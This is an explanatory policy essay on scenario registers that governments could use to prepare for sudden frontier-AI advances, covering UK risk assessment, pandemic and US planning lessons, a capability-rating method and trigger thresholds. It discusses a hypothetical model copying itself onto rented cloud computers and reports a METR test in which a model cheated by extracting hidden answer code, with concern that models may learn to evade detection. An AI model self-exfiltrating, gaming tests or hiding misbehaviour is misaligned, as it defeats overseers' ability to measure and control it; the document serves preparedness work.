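# Scenario registers for government preparedness against sudden advances in frontier AI

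## What a scenario register is and where existing risk registers fall short

A scenario register is a table of possible shocks that a government keeps up to date and uses to plan its responses. For each shock, planners record what would trigger a response, which body would lead it, what officials would do in the first 24 hours and the first week, and how to measure whether the government is ready. A scenario register for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) covers sudden advances and their consequences. For example, a model might turn out to be able to break into well-defended computer networks, or its developer might face a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, contain or stop an AI system.

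One scenario with all its fields makes up an entry. The trigger threshold is an observable condition, agreed in advance, that starts a stated response. The indicative lead owner is the body provisionally named to lead that response, subject to confirmation when the event occurs, since a real crisis may fall between departments in a way that nobody foresaw. Readiness metrics are measurable tests of whether officials could carry out the response in time. A blank entry looks like this:

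| Field | What the planner fills in |
|---|---|
| Scenario | What the AI model does or proves able to do, and how the government learns of it |
| Trigger threshold | The observable condition that starts the response, and who confirms that it has occurred |
| Indicative lead owner | One named body, with the bodies that support it |
| First-24-hour actions | Each action, who takes it and under what legal power |
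| First-week actions | The same, with the decisions that ministers will face by the end of the week |
| Readiness metrics | A test for each critical action, the pass mark, and the date and result of the last attempt |

A model capability is something an AI model can do, and a response capability is something a government can do in a crisis, such as verifying a developer's claim or ordering a shutdown. Each entry in a scenario register links a change in model capability to the response capabilities needed to deal with it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself out of its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, a government can ask who would detect it today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult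 and what legal power it would use to stop the model.

### Risk registers, playbooks and forecasts

A risk register ranks threats by likelihood and impact to help a government decide which ones to worry about, but it may not include any plans for dealing with them. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a House of Lords select committee, records Lord Harris of Haringey's complaint that the British register did not list mitigations beside the risks, as an ordinary risk register would.

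A response playbook has the opposite gap. It sets out how to handle an incident once somebody has decided that there is one. For example, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises responders to secure logs, record which versions of the model were involved, restrict access, document the full sequence of prompts and outputs, and find out whether they can reproduce the behaviour. Most of that advice would fit the first-24-hours field of many register entries. A scenario register adds the earlier decision about whether an event counts as an incident and who should handle it.

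A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event. Mengesha and colleagues note that expert timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude, which makes dates a poor basis for a plan. A trigger threshold needs no date, because the response starts when the condition occurs, whether in 2027 or in 2040. Planners still have to rely on prediction to some extent, because choosing which scenarios go into the table requires judging what could happen.

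Officials can also use entries outside a crisis. In a tabletop exercise, they play decision-makers and discuss what to do as an entry's scenario unfolds. In a policy stress test, they use an entry to find where a law, plan or policy would fail in a demanding scenario.

### Capability surprises

A capability surprise occurs when an AI model proves able to do something important earlier, or much better, than the government had planned for. An advance that researchers had expected for years still counts as a surprise if no ministry had prepared for it.

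Some surprises come to light in testing, when the developer or a government body runs an evaluation (a structured test of a model's capabilities or behaviour) and the result is far above what anyone had planned for. In Britain that body is the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart is the evaluation centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, known as CAISI and, in documents from October 2026, as CAISSI. At this point there may be no victims, the public may not know, and the model may not be on the market. The government has some time, but it has to decide whether to believe the result and whether to act on it before any harm occurs. Deciding whether to believe it is difficult. Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' published danger thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed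 one.

Officials discover other surprises through an incident, such as an attack, an outage or a model operating where it should not be. They must then work out the cause while the damage continues. Private companies hold most of the evidence they need, and the developer will have the fastest access to it.

A register needs some entries triggered by evaluation results and others triggered by incidents. Testing can give weeks or months of warning, but the government also needs a plan for dangerous abilities that the tests missed or that nobody tested for. The same model capability may therefore need two entries. In the first days after an evaluation result, the government would check the result and discuss delaying release, whereas after an incident it would isolate damaged systems and trace the source.

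In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, through evaluations, deployment gates and limits on use, and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response when prevention fails. Mengesha considers this neglect structural, because a robust response benefits many while the costs fall on a few, so nobody invests enough.

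### The UK's national risk assessment

Britain assesses its risks more openly than most countries, so it is a useful test of what an ordinary risk register can do. The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the government's internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. *National Risk Register 2026*, which the UK Government published on 14 July 2026, is the public version and covers 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then place it on a grid with five bands of likelihood and five of impact.

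Mengesha and colleagues make three objections to this system as a way of preparing for AI. They argue that the NSRA excludes emerging risks more than two years away, excludes anything less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, and treats AI as a chronic risk. They base the first two objections on a 2018 journal article and the 2021 Lords report, so both need checking against the current edition of the NSRA.

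The two-year horizon no longer applies to all risks. Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the Lords committee explained that officials had cut the period from five years to two in 2019. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now assess non-malicious risks over five years and malicious ones, such as cyber attacks, over two. An accidental loss of control would presumably be assessed over five years and a criminal's use of an AI model over two.

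A two-year horizon is not obviously too short for a field that changes month by month. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute made a better criticism to the Lords about what they called the velocity of a risk, or how fast it can go from unlikely to likely. Updating the register more often would help with this in a way that a longer horizon would not, and the government says it now reassesses risks more often.

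It is harder to tell whether the NSRA has a likelihood floor. Hilton, who drew on interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants, reported that officials considered risks below 1 in 100,000 a year but left them out of the NSRA document. The government doesn't mention this floor when it describes its method in the 2026 guide, but officials may still apply one internally. The lowest published band is "below 0.2%" over the assessment period. For a five-year risk, that is about 1 in 2,500 a year, so an event expected once in 3,000 years and one expected once in 90,000 years would fall in the same band.

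The floor may matter less than it seems, since Mengesha and colleagues themselves cite forecasts that put severe AI risks well above it. The bigger problem is that applying any floor requires an estimate of likelihood. The Lords committee found that these estimates can be uncertain by at least a factor of ten, particularly for malicious risks, where statistics are lacking. Hilton argued that assessors then end up dropping risks based on very speculative estimates.

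The objection about chronic risk still holds, because the government's 2026 guide continues to list the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, and acute risks as discrete events that need a sudden emergency response. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, a separate document, gives the details and covers 26 medium- to long-term risks. AI enters the acute register indirectly, because departments must explain how chronic risks make acute events worse, and the government notes that AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. But none of the seven risks added in 2026 is an AI event as such. They include interference in democracy, a cyber attack on water infrastructure, digital resilience failure and accidental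 damage to the gas network.

Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress. Jarvis (2026), in a Cabinet Office answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, was asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI risk register did include such scenarios, but gave no triggers, lead bodies or timed actions for them.

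The Cabinet Office explains in *Risk assessment methodology* that the NSRA aims to cover a representative range of risks, not every risk, so that planners can prepare for the consequences that many risks share. Hospitals need backup generators in a blackout whether a storm or an AI model brought down the grid. This approach is reasonable for familiar kinds of damage. It helps much less when the response has to act on the AI system itself, for instance by cutting off its computing power, and hardly at all when an evaluation has revealed a danger but there are no consequences yet to manage.

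A small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests the same. They judged that existing institutions could partly absorb AI-enabled biological and cyber crises but not loss of control. They supplied the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 response capabilities on their list, so the result is only an informed opinion.

### Influenza and COVID-19

British pandemic planning shows what can go wrong even when a government ranks the right kind of disaster near the top. According to Mengesha and colleagues, pandemic influenza ranked highest in the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The House of Lords committee recounts that in the 2017 edition, officials gave influenza and emerging infectious diseases the same likelihood score, four out of five. But they estimated that an influenza pandemic might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while a new infectious disease, a category that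 included novel coronaviruses, might kill up to 100. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19.

The plans followed the scenario. Hilton found that the health department's influenza strategy hardly discussed ways to slow transmission beyond possible school closures and isolating the ill, and did not discuss lockdowns at all. Preparations also did not allow for people who spread the virus without symptoms. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry said in a statement on its *Module 1 Report* that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, that nobody had properly tested it, and that ministers neither applied nor adapted it when the pandemic came.

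Lack of imagination is only part of the explanation. In 2016 officials ran Exercise Alice, which simulated a large outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. They concluded, among other things, that they needed clarity about quarantine and self-isolation, and a plan for sampling the community for infection. Officials already had a scenario much closer to COVID-19, but the main strategy did not change.

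A government could repeat the influenza planners' failure if it wrote one vivid loss-of-control entry in a scenario register and built its whole response around the details. To guard against this, it should write several dissimilar entries for the same kind of danger and change the plan when an exercise shows that it is wrong. The government has applied part of this lesson to pandemics. The 2026 register includes "disease X", an unknown pathogen, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a catastrophic impact score, but it has no equivalent entry for an unknown AI model.

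### The closest official documents

The inquiry pushed the government towards something like a scenario register. In its progress report on the inquiry's recommendations, the UK Government (2025) said that the Cabinet Office had written internal operational plans for every catastrophic risk. Each plan sets out indicative thresholds for the Cabinet Office to take over the response, as well as structures, roles and the data that officials expect to need. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the system operator to restore supply while the Cabinet Office coordinated everyone else. The plans therefore cover the trigger and the owner for each scenario, and perhaps some of the early actions. The government tests response capabilities separately, through its National Capabilities Assessment. But the operational plans are internal and cover only catastrophic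 risks on the acute list, so AI, which is classified as a chronic risk, does not get a plan this way.

No government is known to have published an AI scenario register with every field filled in for each scenario. The think tank CNAS (2025) described the US AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that leaves gaps in coverage and open questions about who has authority to act. Mengesha and colleagues found no existing resource that systematically maps a wide range of AI scenarios to the response capabilities they require, and their own method deliberately leaves out triggers.

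## How planners choose scenarios and derive what government must be able to do

Before planners can fill in the other fields of a register, they have to choose its scenarios and work out what a government would need to do in each one. They can't rely on likelihood to choose, because nobody knows which AI scenarios are most likely, and even the most likely one is unlikely to happen as described. Mengesha and colleagues therefore consider it unwise to invest heavily in any single scenario.

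### Planning without a best guess

Another approach, Robust Decision Making, is one of the main methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have promoted it for more than twenty years. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual practice of using models and data to describe a best-estimate future. Analysts use a computer to test a proposed plan against a great many plausible futures, and look for what the futures in which it fails have in common. Then they change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that works acceptably in most futures, even if another plan would do better in any particular one.

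In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019) apply the method to long-term water planning, where past records have become a poor guide to future supply. A water agency can check whether a new reservoir would meet demand in both dry and wet futures without deciding which is more likely. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems like climate change.

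AI planners can borrow the principle more easily than the method. Water engineers have models that calculate whether a reservoir will run dry, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI crisis, so people have to judge whether a response would work, one scenario at a time. That limits planners to dozens of scenarios instead of thousands, and the results depend on the quality of those judgements.

### The 15 US National Planning Scenarios

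After the attacks of September 2001, the United States tried to derive its preparedness needs from scenarios. The Homeland Security Council, a presidential advisory body, wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

GAO's *Homeland Security*, a July 2005 report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the Department of Homeland Security used scenarios to identify the capabilities needed for a response. Officials listed the tasks that each scenario would require and removed the duplicates, which left more than 1,600. They classed about 300 of these as critical, such as those needed to save lives or prevent major damage to property, and then identified 36 response capabilities that covered the critical tasks. The influenza scenario, for example, required officials to give preventive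 medicine to the public. This task became a response capability called mass prophylaxis, with the goal of reaching everyone affected in time to prevent deaths.

The council chose so many terrorist attacks partly because it left out events for which it thought the country already had well-tested responses, and events that would need nothing beyond what another scenario required. It therefore excluded floods, the most frequent natural disaster in the US. Bea (2005), in *The National Preparedness System*, a briefing for Congress, quotes another reason from the draft national goal: attacks with weapons of mass destruction were the gravest threat and the one for which the country was least prepared. Some state and local officials still objected to the number of terrorism scenarios. The department replied that the scenarios only had to cover the range of responses the country might need, and were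 not predictions or a ranking.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that this selection skewed the list of response capabilities towards terrorism. GAO found less skew. Thirty of the 36 capabilities applied to every kind of emergency, and officials estimated that about 80 per cent of the tasks would be necessary whichever scenario occurred. The other six capabilities were specific to terrorism, and five of those concerned prevention. But GAO did not examine whether the scenarios were appropriate, and a task needed only in a flood might never have been counted.

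The bias is clearer in funding and exercises. Bea notes that federal guidance for 2005 required certain federally funded exercises to use terrorism-related scenarios. Local responders told GAO that grants focused too heavily on terrorism, but the scenarios were not the only cause, because Congress had directed that focus.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast the month after the auditors reported. The planning scenarios already included a Category 5 hurricane hitting a major city, with 1,000 deaths and a million people evacuated, but the federal response still went badly wrong. Listing a scenario does not make a government ready for it. According to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), the department had agreed only that year, after complaints from responders, to shift its focus from preventing terrorism to preparing for all hazards.

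The scenarios also became outdated. Officials had projected 87,000 deaths in the influenza pandemic scenario. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the trade journal Domestic Preparedness published a complaint that this toll was little worse than a bad flu season, when experts were estimating millions of deaths. Federal officials eventually corrected some omissions, and a later *Strategic National Risk Assessment* included floods causing more than $100 million in direct losses.

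### Three hand-picked AI scenarios

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, applied scenario planning to the US government's readiness for AI emergencies. They named a threat, described a plausible way it could unfold, asked how the government would detect it and how it could respond or prevent it, and then listed the gaps. They did this for three scenarios:

- A company uses an AI system to automate its own AI research, progress accelerates, and people lose control of the system.
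- A foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, meaning the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it.
- A company publishes a model's weights, and users get around its safeguards to develop biological weapons.

Working through the details exposed gaps. An executive order then in force required developers to report safety test results to the government, but a company did not have to tell anyone if its employees noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to pass it to, and a senior official might not understand why an AI system that was good at AI research threatened national security. The government could do very little once a model's weights were stolen or public, so Wasil and colleagues concentrated on prevention for those two scenarios. Their ten recommendations include agreeing in advance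 on triggers for emergency plans and holding regular drills.

Three scenarios are too few to show which response capabilities would be useful in general, and these three overlap. The theft scenario has the same AI system, company and social conditions as the loss-of-control scenario. Wasil and colleagues sketch five more, including a coup by the leaders of an AI company, but do not apply the full analysis to them.

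### Sampling scenarios along declared axes

Mengesha and colleagues try to cover a wider range of scenarios and to choose them less arbitrarily. They begin with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. They prefer threats with clear trigger events or tangible harms, because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins and where a government could intervene.

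Within each class, planners choose three axes on which scenarios can differ, each with two possible values. They then look for one scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse; harm is tangible or intangible; AI has or has not recursively improved itself |
| Concentration of power | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does; the actor is or is not authorised to use the AI this way; the AI acts alone or a person approves the decisive step |
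| AI-enabled biological threats | Intended or unintended; authorised or unauthorised; concentrated or diffuse access |
| AI-enabled cyber threats | Intended or unintended; concentrated or diffuse access; AI acts alone or with human approval |

Planners choose combinations for variety, not for how likely they are, and this pushes them towards cases they might not have thought of. For example, the combination "unintended, authorised, diffuse" requires a scenario such as a legitimate laboratory accidentally making a virus more transmissible while using a widely available AI tool. Somebody listing biological threats from memory would probably start with terrorists.

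When several scenarios fit the same combination, planners choose the most severe. They rate severity on three levels: a national crisis (1), a global catastrophe (2) and a threat to humanity's existence (3).

Four classes of eight would make 32 scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues describe their full matrix as 65 response capabilities by 28 scenarios, and elsewhere they count 29 scenarios. They don't explain either count. Some combinations may have had no sensible scenario, but readers cannot tell which are missing or why.

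### Rating the response capabilities

They write each response capability as a pair, a function and a target. For example, "contain" paired with "computing power" means that the government can cut off the computers an AI system runs on. They take four targets from an earlier survey of technical AI governance and add seven that an emergency response might need to act on. Their list contains 65 pairs.

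For every pair in every scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and gives two scores from 1 to 3. If a response capability is not applicable, the rater leaves the rest blank.

| Criterion | What the rater decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation? | Yes or no |
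| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it improve the outcome? | 1 negligible, 2 partial, 3 major |
| Externalities (X) | How much harm would using it cause? | 1 low, 2 significant, 3 severe |

Effectiveness and externalities get separate scores because an action can work very well and still do a lot of damage. A combined score could be middling and hide both facts.

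Ratings of a response capability's effectiveness, necessity and externalities depend heavily on when the government acts. Raters therefore divide the scenario into points in time and find the earliest one at which the capability is needed, a well-meaning government would know about the need and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They then rate the capability as if the government acted at that point.

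Raters assess deployability differently, because acting later gives a government more time to improvise. They consider the last point before the action would become less effective or more harmful, and ask whether an unprepared government could have carried it out by then.

### One scenario through the gates

This example pairs the earlier case of the unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers with the response capability "contain computing power". The procedure comes from Mengesha and colleagues, but the dates and ratings are illustrative.

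| Point in time | Is there a need? | Would the government know and agree to act? | Can it reach the copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: the model is still on the developer's computers | No | – | – |
| Day 1: copies are running on rented computers, unnoticed | Yes | No | No |
| Day 3: the developer traces them to one cloud provider and warns the government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Day 10: copies have spread to providers in several countries | Yes | Yes | Only some |

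Raters would assess the action on day 3. By then it is applicable, and cutting off the copies could end the crisis if they are all with one provider, so effectiveness is 3. Necessity is harder to judge because the provider might switch off the computers voluntarily, which would be a substitute for a government order. A rater who thinks the provider might refuse or delay would answer yes on necessity. If the provider has to shut down computers that other customers use, externalities might be 2.

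To rate deployability, the rater considers the days before the copies spread. The government has about a week to find a legal power, identify the right people at the provider and confirm that the shutdown worked. A rater who doubts that an unprepared government could do this would answer no, which means the government must prepare the action in advance.

Raters also have to decide what else the government can do. By convention, they assume that it lacks the response capabilities that would come earlier in the chain and has the ones that come later. In this example, the developer traces the copies because the rater assumes that the government cannot find them itself. The rater also assumes that the government can repair any damage after the shutdown.

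### From ratings to priorities

Once the matrix is complete, a government applies a decision rule, which is a set of conditions. It scores each response capability by the share of scenarios in which the capability meets every condition.

| Decision rule | Conditions | Example above, with severity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret: helps without backfiring | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Counts |
| Decisive-only: changes the course of the crisis | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Counts |
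| Do-no-harm: helps at operational cost alone | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Does not count |
| Load-bearing: helps and has no substitute | N = yes, E ≥ 2 | Counts |
| Worst-case: as above, in the severest scenarios only | N = yes, E ≥ 2, severity = 3 | Does not count |

A cautious government and a bold one can apply different rules to the same ratings. If a response capability ranks highly under nearly all of those rules, both can agree to build it without settling their other differences.

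The rules' names are somewhat stronger than their conditions justify. An action can count as "no-regret" even if it has significant harmful side effects, which a government could easily regret. None of the rules considers the cost of building a response capability, or whether the government could improvise it. Mengesha and colleagues say that the ratings can be used to produce an ordering but not to decide how to divide a budget.

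### What the pilot found

The pilot covered 13 of the 65 response capabilities, and at most two team members rated each one. The team calls the results preliminary and attributes the limited coverage to a shortage of person-hours. A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would have 1,820 cells, most requiring several judgements.

Coordination is useful in almost every scenario but rarely ends a crisis by itself. Institutional mobilisation, which means getting the relevant public bodies working on the crisis, and joint international action ranked highest under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, institutional mobilisation met the conditions in only 4 per cent of scenarios (about one), while containing an AI system's deployment had the highest share, at 32 per cent (about nine).

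The rating conventions may have favoured coordination. Officials usually need to coordinate before they can contain anything, so raters assumed that later containment measures would be available when they judged coordination, but that the earlier steps were missing when they judged containment. Even if the ranking is wrong, appointing a lead institution and checking contacts with AI companies and allied regulators require few enough resources to be worth doing.

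For some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged that 12 of the 13 response capabilities were each at least partly effective and impossible to replace. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that one gap could make the whole response fail, and that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". Yes-or-no answers from one or two people are weak support for such a strong conclusion. Twelve was also the maximum, and other scenarios needed fewer. In an emergency, a partial response might give a government time to find a substitute for what it lacks.

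The pilot gives a government reason to look for gaps before a crisis. The raters thought that an unprepared government would usually be unable to deploy 12 of the 13 response capabilities in time. They put the gap between what was needed and what a government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control, 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber threats. The order is plausible, since governments already have public health agencies and cyber response teams but have never had to contain a rogue AI system.

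The team looked for response capabilities needed only in existential scenarios and found a single family, the containment of computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. This would give governments a short list of capabilities to build as insurance against the worst cases. But only seven scenarios had the highest severity rating, and the team had not rated the severity of the cyber scenarios.

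Scenarios within the same threat class differed from one another about as much as the classes did. If larger studies confirm this, a government should not expect one loss-of-control plan to work for every loss-of-control crisis. In one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 response capabilities was indispensable. The team suggests that either the list was missing something or emergency response was the wrong way to handle the problem.

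More raters would help, though they would still be guessing about actions that no government has taken. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that some experts argue each case in words while others turn the arguments into scores, so that disagreements reflect different judgements and not different uses of the scale. They also tried language models as scorers, and say that anyone who does this should first check the models' scores against experts' scores.

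### Do lists of scenarios narrow attention?

Planners who write a list of scenarios may prepare only for what is on it. The terrorism exercises and the mild influenza scenario in the United States support this worry, as does Britain's experience of planning for influenza and then facing COVID-19. A vivid scenario can also make its details seem more certain than they are.

Mengesha and colleagues accept that any selection introduces bias. They propose committing to the axes in advance, so that everyone can see how the planners chose. But visibility alone would not have fixed the American scenarios. Critics in 2005 could already see that 12 of the 15 were terrorist attacks, and officials defended the selection anyway.

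Axes are more useful because planners who use them have to fill the gaps. If the Homeland Security Council had divided its scenarios evenly between deliberate and non-deliberate events, it would have needed seven or eight natural disasters or accidents instead of three. The unexplained difference between 32 scenarios and 28 also matters for this reason, since planners lose this benefit if they can leave combinations empty without giving a reason.

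The six axes also omit how fast a crisis develops, whether the government learns of it from an evaluation or an incident, and whether the developer is in the country or abroad. Each of these would change what officials have to do on the first day. But adding a fourth axis to each class would double the number of combinations to 64 and expand the full matrix to 4,160 cells.

Choosing the more severe scenario for each combination also biases the selection. The team's scenarios all fit at least two of the five futures in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, but they fit its fast-progress future better than its slow one. Leaving out probabilities does not make the method neutral either, because if every scenario counts equally, types with more scenarios implicitly get more weight.

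Even so, declared axes are better than a hand-picked list, because critics can point to a missing axis or an empty combination and ask planners to fill the gap. Planners would still have to revise the scenarios at agreed points, or the scenarios would go out of date, as the American ones did.

### Triggers and actual readiness

The method covers only part of what a register needs. Mengesha and colleagues assess what a generically competent government would require, and leave it to later audits to find out what any particular state has. The two could differ greatly, since a government can cut off computing power more easily when the data centres are in its own country than when the country rents its computing from abroad.

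Without triggers, officials would have to decide whether a warning from one company was enough evidence to switch off another company's computers. The rater in the worked example skips this decision by assuming that a well-meaning government would agree to act on day 3, when the developer calls.

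## Which trigger thresholds should start a response

Officials set trigger thresholds before a crisis to settle how much evidence is enough to act on. They can tie a threshold to an evaluation result, a change in the rate of AI progress, a developer's own declaration or an incident.

| Trigger | What it detects | How early | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation result | A dangerous ability that somebody thought to test for | Before release, if testers get access in time | The developer, and any outside testers it admits |
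| Change in the rate of progress | Models improving faster than planners had assumed | Possibly months ahead of any harm | Outside testers for released models, developers for unreleased ones |
| Developer's declaration | The company's view that a model has, or may have, crossed one of its own thresholds | Often before release, but at a time the company chooses | The developer |
| Incident | Harm or a near miss, including from abilities nobody tested for | Only after something has gone wrong | The developer at first, then victims, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and journalists |

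A change in the rate of progress can show a government that all the entries in its register are out of date, which a test of one model would not show. But the government needs results from several models to tell a real acceleration from one unusual result.

A company's announcement can prompt a government to act even when nobody has agreed on a trigger threshold. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the US government's June 2026 order on frontier AI to Anthropic's April announcement that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic chose when to give that warning, and officials decided how to respond afterwards.

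### If-then commitments

Leading developers already publish thresholds, usually as if-then commitments. A company promises that if a model proves to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will put certain safeguards in place or, if it cannot, delay release or further development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, includes a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

At most, these commitments bind the developers that make them. The company sets the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it and can revise the document later. It can also promise only what a company can do, such as guarding a model's weights more closely or postponing a launch. It cannot promise that a health ministry will warn hospitals or that a government will use its emergency powers. A government that learns from the news that a model has crossed a company's threshold has no duty to act and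 may have no plan.

Planners can still borrow the if-then form. A register entry might state that if a developer declares a model Critical, AISI will request the test data that day and the lead owner will call a meeting. A company could avoid this response by not making the declaration, so the entry should also have a trigger that doesn't depend on the company's judgement.

### How far published thresholds diverge

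Planners who use developers' thresholds must also choose which developer's to follow, because the same model could count as dangerous under one company's thresholds and acceptable under another's.

Legal thresholds also differ, and the differences are easier to measure. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the conditions that make an incident reportable under two AI laws and under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance.

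| Law | What can make an incident reportable |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to a person's health, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, among other grounds |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion |
| DORA | Several measures, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, two or more EU countries affected, and costs above €100,000 |

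Serious harm to one person could be enough to meet the EU AI Act's threshold, while California's SB 53 requires harm to more than 50 people. The financial thresholds in SB 53 and DORA differ by a factor of roughly 10,000. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, but falls below both of SB 53's thresholds. The EU AI Act, by contrast, gives developers no measurable standard for what makes harm "serious". Gomez and colleagues prefer DORA's approach, in which firms check an incident against several moderate, countable measures.

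For models that have not yet caused harm, the EU sets a threshold based on the computing power used in training. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Officials can check this figure early and easily, but they can learn little from it about what a particular model can do. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends using computing power as an initial filter and evaluations as a complement. It also advises policymakers to consider how well a definition tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how easily they can change it.

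### When the scoring rule decides the result

Even a precise number may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes 50% of the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

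METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result under two other rules. The last column applies a hypothetical 24-hour trigger to each result.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does a 24-hour trigger fire? |
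|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Each rule has some merit. A model that breaks the rules of a task has not shown that it can do the task, but a government worried about hacking might see the ability to get around rules as part of the danger. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between these views, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

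METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Even under its usual rule, 24 hours falls inside the confidence interval, so the measurement cannot show whether the model has passed the threshold. A trigger designed to fire when the upper end of the interval passed 24 hours would have fired under the usual rule as well.

Some of this uncertainty is normal. In an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range was nearly five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was eight times the bottom, or three doublings, even under the usual rule. A trigger based on the rate of progress would have the same problem, since one result this imprecise fits both steady progress and a sudden jump.

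METR reached a conclusion anyway, using other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This seems sensible, but it means expert judgement decided the matter after the measurement failed. A register entry should therefore specify the scoring rule, which part of the interval counts, and who will decide if the test fails.

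METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on its private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but cautions the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. A government that wants to use such a result as a trigger should have its own right to see it.

METR also warns that good behaviour in tests may become harder to interpret. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, which was fairly overt. If future models misbehave much less, they may be safer, or they may have learned to evade detection. In the second case, a trigger that counts observed misbehaviour could stop firing even though the danger had grown.

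### How often a flag would be a false alarm

A test that is usually right can still produce many false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose that 10% of models are past a threshold, and that a test flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models:

- 100 are past the threshold, and the test flags 90 of them.
- 900 are not, and the test flags 45 of them.

The test therefore flags 135 models, of which 90 are past the threshold. A flag is right about two times in three. The same calculation in one line is:

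(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.67

A government that tested 20 frontier models a year could expect to flag about three as dangerous, one of them wrongly, and would miss a dangerous model about once every five years.

How often a flag is right depends heavily on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If only 1% of models were past the threshold, the same test's flags would be right about 15% of the time. This is a problem for planners who want to avoid probabilities, because they cannot interpret a flag without some idea of the base rate.

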